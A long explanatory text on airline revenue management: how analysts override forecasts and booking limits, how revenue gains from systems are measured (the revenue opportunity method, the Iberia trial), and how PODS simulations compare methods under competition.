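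Analysts may raise a demand forecast to get higher prices, even if they don't expect more customers. At the US airline that Hortaçsu and colleagues studied, analysts thought the pricing system was setting prices too low, so they inflated the forecasts to make seats look scarcer. They could adjust demand in seven ways, and most often they multiplied it by the same factor on several routes at once. The resulting forecasts were 15% higher than actual bookings on average, nearly 25% higher early in the booking period and 8% higher close to departure.

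Analysts change bid prices when they see a systematic error or a sudden shift in bookings. At Schütze and colleagues' airline they compare each leg's bookings and yield with the previous year's, and can then multiply the bid price, add to it, or set a minimum or maximum. These methods have different effects:

| Calculated bid price | Multiplied by 1.5 | With $50 added | With a minimum of $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
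| $0 | $0 | $50 | $100 |
| $40 | $60 | $90 | $100 |
| $150 | $225 | $200 | $150 |

A multiplier has no effect when the bid price is zero, as it often is on a flight that the system expects to depart with empty seats. An analyst who expects a late surge in bookings on such a flight has to add an amount to the bid price or set a minimum.

Adjusted fares allow narrower changes, because each applies to one itinerary sold in one place. Analysts often change them for holidays and trade fairs, and can make the change depend on how many days are left or how many seats have sold. They can also make a negative adjusted fare positive, which reopens a class that the system would otherwise never sell. This might make sense on a holiday when few business travellers fly and buy-down is less of a threat.

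Overbooking limits apply to a whole flight leg because they depend on aircraft size. When analysts change them, they weigh the revenue from extra bookings against the cost of refusing passengers at the gate.

Analysts can intervene last in the inventory, where the airline records which classes are open. They can accept people from the waiting list, block a class, or cap its sales on a leg, for example to give loyal customers priority or to deal with a cancelled flight. No later step can reverse these changes, but they don't alter the forecast. If the forecast caused the problem, it is likely to return on the next departure.

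After a strike or severe weather, analysts can exclude the affected bookings from the history. In the previous section's example, five departures sold 20, 20, 14, 17 and 20 seats in one class. Excluding the departure that sold 14 raises average bookings from 18.2 to 19.25, before any unconstraining. This makes sense if a strike reduced sales, but if it was just a quiet day, the forecast will be too high. PROS, which sells revenue management software, recommends in its guide *How Airlines Keep Demand Forecasts Accurate in Turbulent Times* setting distorted periods aside first, then adjusting forecasts from the remaining data if the market is still changing.

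### An override on the 100-seat flight

Suppose the analyst hears about a conference and raises expected demand at $400 on the 100-seat flight from 20 to 30, leaving the standard deviation at 7. EMSRb now protects 30 − 0.319 × 7 = 27.8 seats for that class, or about 28. Expected demand for the top two classes together rises from 50 to 60, and their average fare from $310 to $325. EMSRb therefore protects 60 + 0.10 × 12.2 = 61.2 seats, or about 61, from the $150 class.

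| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Expected demand at $400 | 20 | 30 |
| Seats protected for $400 | 18 | 28 |
| Seats protected for $400 and $250 together | 50 | 61 |
| Booking limit at $250 | 82 | 72 |
| Booking limit at $150 | 50 | 39 |

The analyst has added ten customers to the forecast, but the cheapest class has lost eleven seats. It lost the eleventh because the average fare is now higher, which makes it worth protecting slightly more seats, even at the risk that they stay empty.

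If the ten customers come, and enough people want $150 tickets to fill whatever the airline offers, the flight earns about $900 more on average than without the override. If demand at $400 is still 20, the flight earns about $700 less. If these were the only two possibilities, the analyst should make the change when the chance of the extra demand is above about 43%. A smaller increase, say to 25, would be a reasonable response to a rumour.

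The analyst could instead cap the $150 class at 39 directly. The limit on the $250 class would stay at 82, so $250 customers could take some of the seats meant for the conference. The cap would still gain about $800 if the extra demand appeared, nearly as much as the forecast adjustment. But the cap doesn't change when new information arrives. If the conference moved to another city and the analyst corrected the forecast, the cap would remain until someone removed it.

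Tom Bacon, in *When RM becomes revenue 'mismanagement'*, argues that analysts should generally change the system's inputs and let it recalculate the limits. Bacon became a consultant after 25 years in the airline business, and his columns report that experience rather than measurements. In his example, demand for one itinerary rises by 5%. The increase may change nothing if other customers on the same flight pay more, or displace them completely if they pay less. An analyst can't easily work out by hand which will happen.

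How a screen presents a decision can influence the analyst. Schütze and colleagues cite an experiment by Kocabiyikoglu and colleagues in which people kept more seats for high-paying customers when they set protection levels than when they set booking limits, although both describe the same decision.

### Two ways to divide the work

At Schütze and colleagues' airline, no single analyst made all these changes. Under the old system, "forecast" analysts set fares and adjusted demand, while "control" analysts in a separate department worked with the results. The new organisation replaced these jobs with "market" analysts, who deal with prices and how customers respond to them, and "leg" analysts, who deal with the numbers of passengers and seats on each flight.

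| Task | Old job | New job |
|---|---|---|
| Setting fares | Forecast | Market |
| Forecasting how many people will want to travel | Forecast | Leg |
| Forecasting how customers respond to prices | Forecast | Market |
| Adjusting bid prices | Control | Leg |
| Changing adjusted fares | Control | Market |
| Opening and closing classes | Control | Leg |

The new jobs match a change in the software. The old system, a version of the method by Fiig and colleagues, forecast all aspects of demand together. The new one forecasts the number of customers separately from their willingness to pay. It uses the first forecast to calculate bid prices and the second to adjust fares. Management hoped this would make adjusted fares less erratic and the system easier to understand.

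In the old organisation, control analysts managed both legs and itineraries, so they could quickly settle conflicts between the two. However, they couldn't see the forecasts in detail. If a class was closed when they expected it to be open, they had to ask the forecast analysts, who didn't always understand the optimisation, to look for an error. The interviewees described this communication as time-consuming and often laborious. A control analyst in a hurry could lower the bid price instead, which would open the class but leave the wrong forecast in place.

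Forecast analysts had the opposite problem. A control analyst could later overrule an adjustment they had carefully prepared for a trade fair. Schütze and colleagues warn that separating the jobs this way encourages people to concentrate on their own step and neglect the final result.

Leg analysts in the new organisation can follow a problem from the demand forecast to the bid price to the open classes, and correct it where it starts. The interviewees looked forward to this. But if too few classes are open and the bid price seems right, the cause may be an adjusted fare, which is a market analyst's responsibility. At the hub described in section 4, where 30 arriving flights connect to 30 departing ones, each flight carries passengers on 31 itineraries. A leg analyst may therefore have to consult several market analysts, each of whom works with several leg analysts.

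The two groups can also undo each other's work. Suppose a class has an adjusted fare of $90 on a flight with a bid price of $100, so the class is closed. A market analyst raises the adjusted fare to $120 to open it. A leg analyst, seeing strong bookings, raises the bid price to $130, and the class closes again. Each may have had a good reason, but the airline hasn't decided which reason matters more. In practice the leg analyst's decision usually stands, because leg analysts also control which classes are open.

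Some leg analysts complained that they would be responsible for a flight's revenue without controlling the forecast of how customers respond to prices. Schütze and colleagues don't say which organisation is better, and they had no revenue figures to judge by.

### Why a better system did not replace the analysts

The airline employed as many analysts under the new design as under the old one, and they could still override every automated result. Experts there believed that better software would eventually reduce the number of adjustments. Schütze and colleagues doubt this. They argue that the airline employed analysts because it assumed the system had flaws, and that the analysts had become very skilled at finding them.

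This explanation is plausible but hard to test. People whose job is to find flaws may also find some that aren't there, and the number of analysts could have stayed constant simply because of management's staffing decisions during a difficult transition. The researchers predict that analysts will matter for as long as airlines let them make adjustments, but this leaves open whether airlines should let them.

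Three firmer reasons explain why the new software left work for people. It separated two parts of the forecast but still based both on past sales, which contain no information about a competitor that starts flying next month. It also produced a new set of estimates for analysts to check. And the airline asked analysts to pursue aims other than revenue, such as favouring loyal customers, which an optimization program doesn't include unless someone adds them.

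The job has become more technical as a result. American's early analysts mostly decided how many discount seats to offer on a flight. Analysts at this airline have to work out whether a closed class reflects a wrong demand forecast, a wrong estimate of price sensitivity, or a correct calculation they didn't expect. They also do this for many flights at once. In an experiment by Bendoly that Schütze and colleagues cite, handling more tasks simultaneously increased both stress and mistakes.

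Analysts may spend much of their day on other work. The consultancy ZS claims that they spend 45% of their time on reactive activities such as email, unproductive meetings and reports for executives.

Some overrides are routine enough to automate. Bacon's *Man vs machine on the battlefield of airline revenue management* gives two typical rules: close a low fare class if the flight is 80% booked two weeks before departure, and open it if the flight is less than 50% booked three weeks before. Bacon reports that easyJet described at a conference how a program could learn such rules from analysts' past changes. But the program would learn their bad habits too, so the airline would first have to find out which changes had helped.

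### How overrides go wrong

Two teams can correct for the same event without knowing it. Suppose a forecast analyst raises the demand forecast on the example flight from 20 to 30 for the conference, and a control analyst who can't see that adjustment cuts the booking limit for the $150 fare further, from 39 to 28. That leaves 72 seats protected for an expected 60 customers. Even if the conference goes ahead, the second correction loses about $500, more than half of what the first one gained. If the extra demand never appears, the two corrections together cost about $1,700.

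Hortaçsu and colleagues describe a similar risk between pricing and revenue management. If the pricing department raises every fare to cover fuel costs while analysts raise their forecasts for a busy season, prices tend to rise by more than either department intended.

An analyst can also duplicate a correction the system makes itself. If the analyst multiplies the forecast of 20 by 1.5, and early conference bookings then lead the system to raise its own forecast to 28, the adjusted forecast becomes 42. Entering a fixed figure of 30 avoids this, but the forecast then stays at 30 even if bookings point to 35.

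Fixed figures are a particular problem when analysts forget to remove them. If the conference adjustment stays in place on later departures, each of those flights loses about $700 on average, provided there is enough demand at $150. The conference bookings can also cause trouble if nobody marks them as an event, because the system will use them to forecast ordinary days.

*The challenges and realities of retailing in a COVID-19 world* describes a retailer's solution to the same problem.

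According to this 2021 paper, staff there apply standard rules every week to decide which overrides to remove. They return to the system's forecast once it has caught up with their own, and they compare the errors of the two forecasts. In *How to avoid bias when revenue management is a ‘human activity’*, Bacon suggests that airlines use alerts modelled on financial traders' "stop loss" limits, so that an analyst has to reconsider a wrong assumption before it becomes expensive.

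Analysts can also mistake chance for a trend, because they will always find some unusual flights if they look for them. On the example flight, where demand at $400 averages 20 with a standard deviation of 7, at least 27 people will ask for that fare on about one departure in six, even if nothing has changed. If an airline had 2,000 such flights a day, about 350 of them would look this strong on any given day, and about 60 would do so two days in a row.

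The system faces the same difficulty, and analysts can change how quickly it reacts. Suppose it uses exponential smoothing and gives the latest departure a weight of 10%. One departure with 27 customers raises the forecast from 20 to 20.7. But if demand really has risen to 30, the forecast is only about 24 after five departures. With a weight of 50%, it would be almost 30 by then, but a single departure with 27 customers would raise it from 20 to 23.5 even if demand hadn't changed. Bacon, in *Why demand forecasting is a bit like ‘tracking the storm’*, writes that systems largely ignore sudden changes by default, and that analysts can choose a faster setting when they know the market has changed.

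Knowing why bookings rose is more useful than watching them for another day. Reuters Events' *Why statistics + storytelling = reliable revenue management* advises analysts to ask the sales, marketing and scheduling departments whether the rise had a one-time cause. Raising a forecast after one strong departure, without knowing the cause, only makes the system more sensitive to chance.

Analysts who do have outside information often adjust too far, according to Reuters Events' *How to forecast more accurately*, which recommends measuring bias as well as accuracy. A forecaster who is five passengers too high on two flights is as accurate as one who is five too high on one and five too low on the other, but only the first forecaster is biased towards overestimating. The airline that Hortaçsu and colleagues studied judges its staff partly on forecast bias. They suggest this discourages very large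 adjustments, and analysts there did quickly lower forecasts that were more than 50% too high.

The desire for full planes leads to a different mistake, selling too many cheap tickets. Bacon points out that empty seats are easy to see, whereas a plane filled this way looks like a success. Cleophas and Schüetze (2022), in *Decision biases in revenue management revisited*, asked people in a laboratory to sell a limited number of units to customers who arrived one at a time. The participants' decisions combined optimism about later customers with a fear of losses, and they did worse when customers' willingness to pay changed during the sale, as it does before a flight. Airline experts suggested that the researchers also test a cautious strategy used in practice, selling a minimum number of seats to anyone who asks before becoming selective.

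On the example flight with its original forecast, an analyst might leave every class open until 60 seats are sold. If the $150 customers book first, they take all 60, ten more than EMSRb allows. The flight then carries about 97 passengers on average instead of 95, but earns about $480 less.

Chief executives can press for this kind of override. Bacon describes some who see empty seats and demand lower fares, then see the average fare fall and demand that analysts close the cheap classes again. An analyst can carry out either order in a few keystrokes, replacing thousands of calculated limits at once.

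## Measuring the revenue that a system adds

An airline that installs a revenue management system and earns more the next year can't be sure the system caused the increase. In a nine-month trial at Iberia, the Spanish airline, some flights stayed under the existing methods throughout. *Proving the performance of a new revenue management system* (Talluri, Castejon and colleagues, 2009) reports that these flights earned between 9% and 17% more per seat than in the same weeks a year earlier. If Iberia had installed new software that year, a before-and-after comparison would have credited the software with a gain that also occurred under the old methods.

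The comparison can also make a good system look bad. South African Airways replaced single-flight control with network control in 2014, the year an Ebola outbreak reduced its West African business. Its annual loss rose from R1.6 billion to R5.6 billion at about the same time, according to Githiri's (2016) master's thesis on the change. Blaming the software for the whole increase would be the same mistake as crediting it with a good year.

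Choosing a different measure doesn't solve the problem. Githiri notes that adding one long-haul route raises the average ticket price and lowers revenue per seat-kilometre, even if the airline controls its seats exactly as before.

### The revenue opportunity method

American Airlines' operations research group developed a method that compares each flight with itself. Once the flight has left, the airline works out what it could have earned from the same customers at the same fares:

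1. Estimate how many people wanted each fare, by unconstraining the bookings. The airline also has to identify customers who took this flight only because another was closed, or it will count them on both.
2. Calculate revenue with no control. The airline imagines accepting everyone in the order they asked until the aircraft was full, with no booking limits and no overbooking.
3. Calculate revenue with perfect hindsight, by filling the aircraft from the highest fare down.
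4. See where actual revenue falls between the two.

The score is the share of the revenue opportunity that the airline captured:

score = (actual − no control) / (perfect hindsight − no control)

Suppose 26 people wanted the $400 fare on a 100-seat flight, 35 wanted the $250 fare and 65 wanted the $150 fare:

| | No control | Actual | Perfect hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold at $400 | 10 | 22 | 26 |
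| Sold at $250 | 25 | 30 | 35 |
| Sold at $150 | 65 | 48 | 39 |
| Revenue | $20,000 | $23,500 | $25,000 |

The airline captured $3,500 of a possible $5,000, or 70%. It couldn't have calculated this percentage from sales alone. The flight sold exactly 100 tickets, so if those customers were the only demand, all three revenue figures would be $23,500.

The method's main advantage is that a stronger economy or a weaker rival affects all three figures, so the airline doesn't attribute the whole change to good seat control. The airline can also score every departure without running a trial. RTS's *Measuring value of a revenue management system*, a vendor's guide, suggests using the results to find flights that lost revenue through empty seats, too many cheap sales or poor overbooking.

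A score of 50% isn't necessarily poor, because no airline has perfect hindsight. Mak applied the method to EMSR limits in a simulation where average demand was 200 passengers:

| Seats on the aircraft | EMSRa score | EMSRb score |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 53% | 52% |
| 170 | 34% | 34% |
| 190 | 17% | 16% |
| 210 | 5% | 6% |

The scores fell by about nine tenths as the aircraft got bigger, even though neither rule changed. There was also much less extra revenue to earn. With seven fare classes, EMSRb earned 7.7% more than no control on the 150-seat aircraft and almost nothing extra on the 210-seat one. An airline that judges analysts by this score should therefore compare flights that are about equally full, or it will reward analysts for having the busiest routes.

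### When the inputs are wrong

The airline never observes the demand in step 1, so every score depends on an estimate. If the airline overestimates demand at $400 on the example flight by four people, and those four would have asked for seats only after the flight had filled up without controls, perfect-hindsight revenue rises to $26,000. The same $3,500 gain then gives a score of 58% instead of 70%.

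The airline may also have the booking order wrong, because it often stores bookings only at intervals and doesn't know the order within each interval. If it assumes that all the $150 customers came first and all the $400 customers last, it will calculate that the flight without controls would have sold no $400 tickets and earned $18,500. The airline's estimated gain over no control then rises from $3,500 to $5,000, and its score rises to 77%. An error in the no-control figure therefore changes both the score and the estimated dollar gain, while an error in the hindsight figure changes only the score.

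Buy-down makes the score too high. Suppose ten of the customers who paid $150 would have paid $250. With perfect hindsight, the airline would have charged them $250 and earned $26,000 in total, so its true score is 58%. A method that treats them as $150 customers still gives 70%. By the end of the spiral-down example in section 5, this method would put no-control, actual and hindsight revenue all at $5,000 and show no missed opportunity, although the flight had once earned $20,000.

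Temath, Pölt and Suhl (2010), in *On the robustness of the network-based revenue opportunity model*, used simulation to test how much input errors matter. According to Githiri, the researchers calculate the score once from customers' true demand and again from an estimate that contains errors. They consider the method robust if the two results stay similar up to the largest error they would expect in practice. Both limits are judgments, so an airline relying on this test should check how much the results were allowed to differ and how large an error was expected.

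The 2010 tests covered a network on which demand for each fare was independent. Pölt, Suhl and colleagues (2013) reported that the traditional method doesn't give valid results when customers switch between fares, or when the airline controls whole itineraries instead of single flights. They extended the method to cover both cases. An airline that sells tickets with few conditions and uses network control should ask which version its supplier uses before accepting a score.

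### Where the $1.4 billion came from

The most famous figure in revenue management is American Airlines' own estimate that its system was worth $1.4 billion over three years. Smith, Leimkuhler and Darrow, who worked in the group that built the models, reported it in *Yield Management at American Airlines* and expected more than $500 million a year to follow. Robert Crandall, who ran the airline, called the $1.4 billion "incremental revenue", and INFORMS repeated the estimate when it gave the group its 1991 prize for applied operations research. All three sources rely on the same calculation, made by a group that also sold its methods to other companies.

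The period over which American gained the $1.4 billion is also uncertain. Mak, citing a 1990 document by the same group, says it was between 1986 and 1990. The benefit averages about $470 million a year over three years but $280 million over five, and the lower figure is harder to reconcile with the forecast of more than $500 million.

American most likely calculated the total with its revenue opportunity method, adding up the difference between actual revenue and no-control revenue for each flight. The baseline would then be an airline that offered all the same discounts and never limited them, which American had not been since it introduced Super Savers in 1977. The choice of baseline makes an enormous difference. On the hypothetical Chicago–Dallas flight in section 2, the best limit of 70 discount seats earned $26,730:

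| Compared with | Revenue | Gain from the best limit |
|---|---|---|
| Selling the $79 fare without limit | $11,850 | $14,880 |
| Keeping only the $265 fare | $21,200 | $5,530 |
| A cautious limit of 40 discount seats | $24,360 | $2,370 |

An analyst could have set the cautious limit in the last row without an optimizer. Compared with that limit, the software adds less than a sixth of the revenue that it appears to add compared with no control. An airline that couldn't limit its $79 tickets probably wouldn't offer them, so the first row is an unrealistic baseline.

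If American used this method, the total also includes the effect of analysts' work, because actual revenue depends on the limits in force when people booked, including those that analysts had changed. The $1.4 billion is therefore best read as an estimate of what seat control as a whole was worth to American. It doesn't show how much American gained by moving the work from people to software.

### The live trial at Iberia

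An airline can measure the gain from new software by using it on some of its flights and keeping its existing methods on others. A 1987 trial at Western Airlines tested automated EMSR limits this way. Mak describes a later experiment at Delta, in which Catherine Bohutinsky closed some fare classes early on selected flights in alternate weeks and left those flights under normal control in the other weeks. She found that on some flights, but not all, some customers bought a more expensive ticket when a cheaper one was gone.

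The Iberia trial was more ambitious. Talluri and colleagues had spent two years developing a prototype that modelled how customers choose between flights, including competitors' flights. They doubted that a simulation would convince Iberia's managers, so they tested the prototype on paying passengers. The trial eventually compared four methods: the prototype, systems from two vendors, and Iberia's existing mix of software and analysts.

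The trial covered ten routes, some with low-cost competition and some without. Each method controlled the test flights for a week at a time, from Monday to Sunday. Changing over on Mondays reduced the number of passengers who flew out under one method and back under another. All four methods used the overbooking limits from Iberia's existing system, so differences in overbooking couldn't affect the result.

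Analysts worked only with the existing system. After a running-in period, the prototype ran without supervision, and Talluri and colleagues say that keeping analysts away from it was their biggest organisational problem. The analysts also knew they were in a contest. The researchers expected this to improve the analysts' work, which would make them harder to beat.

The four methods had to share nine months, which left only about nine weeks for each. Talluri and colleagues had hoped that differences between weeks would average out, but nine weeks weren't enough. They therefore compared each week with the same week a year earlier and removed Easter, which falls on different dates. They then subtracted the change on other Iberia flights on the same routes, which the existing system controlled throughout:

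| Change in revenue per seat | Existing system with analysts | System 0 (apparently the prototype) | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test flights | +16.4% | +15.4% | +18.3% | +10.8% |
| Comparison flights, same weeks | +14.2% | +9.4% | +16.5% | +9.6% |
| Difference in percentage points | 2.2 | 6.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

On the test flights alone, System 1 did best and the prototype came third. After the adjustment, the prototype was first, 3.8 points ahead of Iberia's existing methods, and both vendors' systems were slightly behind those methods.

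The evidence for the prototype is encouraging but weaker than the ranking suggests. In the first column, the same system controlled both groups of flights, yet the test flights did 2.2 points better. Extra effort by the analysts, the choice of flights, or chance could explain that. The trial could therefore produce a larger difference than either vendor's without any change of system.

Talluri and colleagues give no margin of error for these results. Suppose the weekly difference between test and comparison flights has a standard deviation of six points. With nine weeks for each system, two equally good systems would finish at least 3.8 points apart about 18% of the time. Clearly distinguishing a real gain of two points from chance would take about 72 weeks per system, or nearly three years for two systems taking turns and more than five years for four. Testing more routes at once would shorten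 this, but the benefit is limited because a holiday or a recession affects many routes together.

Another problem is that the comparison flights compete with the test flights for the same passengers. Suppose each flight would normally earn €10,000, and the new system on the test flight sells cheap seats that take €300 of business from the comparison flight. The test flight gains 3%, the comparison flight loses 3%, and the new system appears six points better although Iberia has earned nothing extra. The system might also draw business travellers from the comparison flight and leave it with holidaymakers, while both flights carry as many people as before.

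Comparison flights grew more slowly in the prototype's weeks (9.4%) than in the existing system's (14.2%). But they grew almost as slowly in System 2's weeks, when that system gained little, so weak demand in those weeks is also a plausible explanation. Talluri and colleagues left the formal test for lost sales on the comparison flights to a separate paper.

The prototype's designers also ran the trial, and Iberia's analysts chose the routes and flights. The researchers suspected a slight bias towards routes that were doing badly, because nobody wanted to experiment with the best ones. Even if the 3.8-point lead is real, it doesn't show whether analysts would have made the prototype better or worse, because the trial compared new software working alone with old software plus analysts. The US Airways trial in section 9 is more relevant to that question.

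### Claims of several percent

People in the industry often say that revenue management raises revenue by about 5%. Bacon credits a sophisticated system with "5+%", provided that experienced analysts maintain it and intervene when necessary. He calculates that a department of 50 could be responsible for $1–2 billion a year at a large airline, or $20–40 million per analyst. He doesn't give a baseline or a measurement. The 5% also includes the contributions of both the system and the analysts, so dividing all of it among the analysts credits none of it to the software.

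Githiri gives a general range of 3–7% for revenue gains and cites Belobaba's estimate of 4–6%. He also reports gains of 5% at both Hertz, the car rental company, and a chain of Mexican restaurants, and 4.5% at American in 1985, three years before DINAMO was fully in place. The similarity of these figures is weaker evidence because the businesses did not all measure the gain against the same baseline.

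Bhatia, Boutin and colleagues at the Boston Consulting Group make a smaller claim, that their methods have helped individual airlines raise revenue per seat-mile by 1–2%, and by as much as 20% on particular routes. Their clients already had working revenue management departments, so they had less to gain than an airline starting with no booking controls. The consultants recommend trying each change on a few pilot routes and comparing these with similar routes that keep the old methods. They say most airlines hadn't adopted this approach.

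Their figures come from a firm advertising its services, so clients with poor results are unlikely to be included. Some of the changes also went well beyond seat control. One airline gained more than 2% while it was starting to charge separately for services that the ticket used to include. The 20% gains are from the best routes out of an unstated number. Revenue on a single route can vary by up to 200% from day to day, so a few routes will show large gains by chance.

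Different claims about how much revenue a system adds could all be true. An airline might gain 5% by introducing booking limits, another 2% by improving them, and nothing by replacing one good system with another. The last two figures matter to a buyer that already has a system and analysts, but vendors are more likely to feature the first in a sales presentation.

### What a buyer should ask for

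The airline should insist on a comparison with its present system and analysts, because that is what the new system would replace. If the vendor plans to run its software without analysts, the airline should ideally test both systems with and without analysts. Otherwise it won't know whether a gain came from better software or from ending the analysts' overrides.

A computer should choose at random which flights use the new system in which weeks because, given the choice, the vendor would pick easy routes and the analysts may offer their worst. Before the trial starts, the two sides should agree on its length, the measure of success, and which holidays to leave out. They can estimate how long it must run by splitting past flights that used the same system into two groups and comparing their revenues. If the groups often differ by four points, a short trial can't detect a gain of two.

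A gain of two points is still worth detecting. For an airline with $5 billion in annual revenue, that is $100 million a year, which could easily justify a long trial.

The airline should count revenue across every flight the new system could affect, including its own flights an hour earlier or later. For a network system, it should test groups of connecting flights together. Iberia avoided this difficulty by testing only flights without connections, so its results provide little evidence about network control. If the new system also sets overbooking limits, the airline should subtract the cost of compensating passengers left behind.

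FLYR, a software company, estimates the revenue from new models on past data and puts only the most promising through a live trial. This is a sensible way to avoid losing money on a bad model, but the airline should use the estimate to decide whether to run a trial, and base what it pays on the trial's result. It should ask for that result as a range, so that the board sees "2%, give or take 3" and not just 2%.

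Once the new system controls every flight, the airline has nothing left to compare it with. The airline can keep a small, changing group of flights on the old system for another year, though it may earn a little less on them. This would also show whether the gain lasts after the vendor's best people have left.

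## Comparing methods in simulated airline competition

Covid-19 disrupted Air Canada's trial of a new forecasting method, changing the airline's revenue and schedule so much that the researchers couldn't tell what the forecasts had contributed, according to *Assessing the Impact* (2021). In a computer study before the trial, they had simulated a revenue gain of known size to check how well they could measure it.

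In a simulation, the researcher sets the true demand, which a real airline never observes, and can rerun the same market with only one method changed. A live trial like Iberia's would need years to detect a gain of two points, but a computer can run thousands of departures. The researcher also sees the rival's revenue. *The Value of Revenue Management Innovation in a Competitive Airline Industry* (Wilson, 1995) studies competition by simulation because airlines guard their systems and results closely.

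### How PODS works

Wilson used the Passenger Origin-Destination Simulator (PODS), which Boeing developed in the early 1990s to model how passengers choose between flights. Boeing and MIT have developed it jointly since 1994, adding realistic forecasting and seat control. A run has five steps:

1. The program creates the travellers for one day. Each wants to fly between two cities, for business or leisure, and starts looking for a ticket at a certain time before departure.
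2. It gives each traveller a maximum price, a range of acceptable travel times, a favourite airline, and a dollar cost for each ticket condition the traveller dislikes.
3. Each airline forecasts demand from its own earlier bookings, corrects for closed classes, and sets its booking limits or bid prices. It revises them as departure approaches.
4. Each traveller looks at the tickets still on sale, adds the cost of any conditions and inconvenience to each fare, and buys the one with the lowest total. Travellers who find nothing within their budget stay at home.
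5. Each airline adds the day's bookings to its history, and the next day begins.

*ePODS Airline Management Educational Game* (Belobaba, 2006) gives typical fares for a 1,000-mile trip. One ticket costs $360 and has no conditions, while another costs $180 but requires booking seven days ahead and staying over a Saturday night. Suppose a business traveller shopping ten days ahead would pay $250 to avoid spending Saturday away. The $180 ticket would effectively cost her $430, so she buys the $360 one. If the airline drops the Saturday rule, she buys the $180 ticket instead.

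The simulated airlines forecast only from their own past bookings, without data on a passenger's budget or how much she values a Saturday at home. Those bookings depend on which fare classes the airlines left open, so their forecasts can spiral down as a real airline's can. Researchers discard the first simulated departures, when the airlines have little history, and average the results from the rest.

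Airlines paid for much of this research through the PODS consortium at MIT. According to Belobaba (2004), in *Research Highlights*, its members in November 2004 included Continental, Delta, Northwest, Lufthansa, KLM, SAS and Air New Zealand, and they used the findings to develop their own systems. They had less reason than a software vendor to want a flattering result, but the work concentrated on forecasting and optimization. After Belobaba retired, Laurie Garrow founded a new laboratory at Georgia Tech, and many of its corporate members came from PODS (Georgia Tech, 2023).

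### Gains from passengers and gains from a rival

A new system can raise an airline's revenue by earning more from passengers or by taking business from a competitor. Suppose two airlines each have a 100-seat flight at the same time. First, 160 holidaymakers ask for $150 tickets, then 60 business travellers ask for $400 tickets. Each group splits evenly between the airlines while both have seats.

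| | Airline A | Airline B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither limits cheap seats | $20,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Only A does, selling at most 40 | $30,000 | $15,000 | $45,000 |
| Both do, selling at most 70 each | $22,500 | $22,500 | $45,000 |

When only A limits its cheap seats, B fills up with holidaymakers and every business traveller flies with A. A earns $10,000 more, but half of that is revenue B loses. The other half is new revenue, because 20 business travellers fly in place of 20 holidaymakers.

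B then introduces limits too, and its revenue rises from $15,000 to $22,500. Each airline can truthfully report that its new system raised its revenue by 50%, but both end up earning only 12.5% more than they did at the start.

Wilson ran the same comparison in PODS, with two airlines that each flew the same route once a day, at the same time. The table shows the change in revenue compared with a market where both airlines accepted bookings first come, first served. Demand is the average number of people who wanted to fly, as a share of the seats.

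| | First airline | Second airline | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand 90% of seats** | | | |
| Only the first uses EMSRa | +8.2% | −1.4% | +3.4% |
| Both use EMSRa | +8.2% | +8.4% | +8.3% |
| **Demand 120% of seats** | | | |
| Only the first uses EMSRa | +68.7% | −3.1% | +32.8% |
| Both use EMSRa | +43.1% | +43.2% | +43.2% |

The first airline took much less from its rival than in the example. At 90% demand, the rival's loss was about a sixth of the first airline's gain. Most of the rest came from passengers who found the cheap classes closed and bought more expensive tickets. Both airlines can gain this way, but at their customers' expense.

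At 90% demand, the first airline also kept its whole gain after the rival caught up. At 120% demand, it lost more than a third of the gain, because the rival stopped filling its aircraft with cheap bookings, which had left the late business travellers to the first airline. Wilson considered 120% near the upper limit of what a real market could sustain.

EMSR gained more in his simulations than the 5–6% found in earlier studies of isolated flights, and he thought an uncontrolled rival was the reason. His results for an airline with no competitor make this doubtful. Its revenue rose by nearly 8% at 90% demand, almost as much as with an uncontrolled rival. Competition made a large difference only at 120% demand, where the airline without a competitor gained 37%.

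The schedule can also determine which airline keeps the gain. Wilson gave one airline a morning and an afternoon flight, and gave a smaller competitor a single flight at the same time as the afternoon one. Demand was again 90% of seats. When only the smaller airline used EMSRa, it gained 8.9% per flight. When the larger airline adopted it too, the smaller one's gain fell to 2.2% and the larger one's was 26.9%, both compared with when neither used it. The larger airline had no competitor in the morning, which had half the day's demand but only a third of the seats.

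Results for a single route can be misleading. In another of Wilson's tests, one airline flew nonstop between two cities and the other made a stop on the way. When only the nonstop airline adopted EMSRa, the one-stop airline's revenue from passengers travelling the whole route rose by 14%, because it picked up people the nonstop airline had refused. But these passengers took seats from people making shorter trips, and the one-stop airline's total revenue fell by 0.5%.

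### Network control against a competitor

Belobaba (2002), in *O&D Control*, summarised a decade of research, much of it with PODS, and put the revenue gain from network control at 1–2%, on top of the 4–6% from overbooking and good booking limits on each flight. In simulations with average load factors from 70% to 87%, the gain from network control grew as flights became fuller.

When one airline adopted network control while its competitor kept single-flight limits, the competitor lost revenue, though less than the first airline gained. In other simulations, both airlines earned more when both used network methods. Part of the 1–2% gain may therefore come from competitors, and an airline that keeps its old system may lose revenue even if the system works as well as before.

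Lee (1998), in *Investigation of Competitive Impacts of Origin-Destination Control Using PODS*, tested four network methods against EMSRb in small networks with two airlines. Displacement-adjusted virtual nesting was the most consistent, closely followed by a simple method that ran EMSR on each flight and used bid prices only for connecting passengers. Full network bid prices did worst, partly because the networks were small and partly because the method was sensitive to the forecasts. Lee also found that recalculating virtual nesting more often could reduce revenue.

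Better forecasting can be worth as much as a better optimizer. At an average load factor of 78%, the gain from network control nearly doubled when the airline switched to more advanced forecasting and unconstraining. The new forecasts were higher, so the airline protected more seats for passengers who paid more, though Belobaba didn't think the forecasts were necessarily more accurate.

Virtual nesting lost up to a third of its gain when passengers or travel agents evaded the controls by booking connecting flights separately in a quarter of the cases where they could. Belobaba estimated the realistic gain at about 1.0%, compared with 1.4% if nobody evaded the controls.

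In the later PODS study *Airline Revenue Management with Segmented Continuous Pricing*, Long (2022) studied airlines that quote different customer groups prices from a continuous range. Competitors could reverse the first adopter's gain by changing their fare structures while keeping traditional revenue management.

### When fares have few conditions

Belobaba's 2004 simulations compared traditional fares with the simplified fares that low-cost airlines had made common. The traditional fares ranged from $125 to $625, and every discount required a Saturday night stay. The simplified fares ranged from $125 to $450, and only the cheapest required one. Both required advance purchase for discounts.

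| | Traditional fares | Simplified fares |
|---|---|---|
| Seats filled | 74.6% | 77.8% |
| Total revenue | $64,716 | $55,221 |
| Gain from booking limits | 5% | over 8% |

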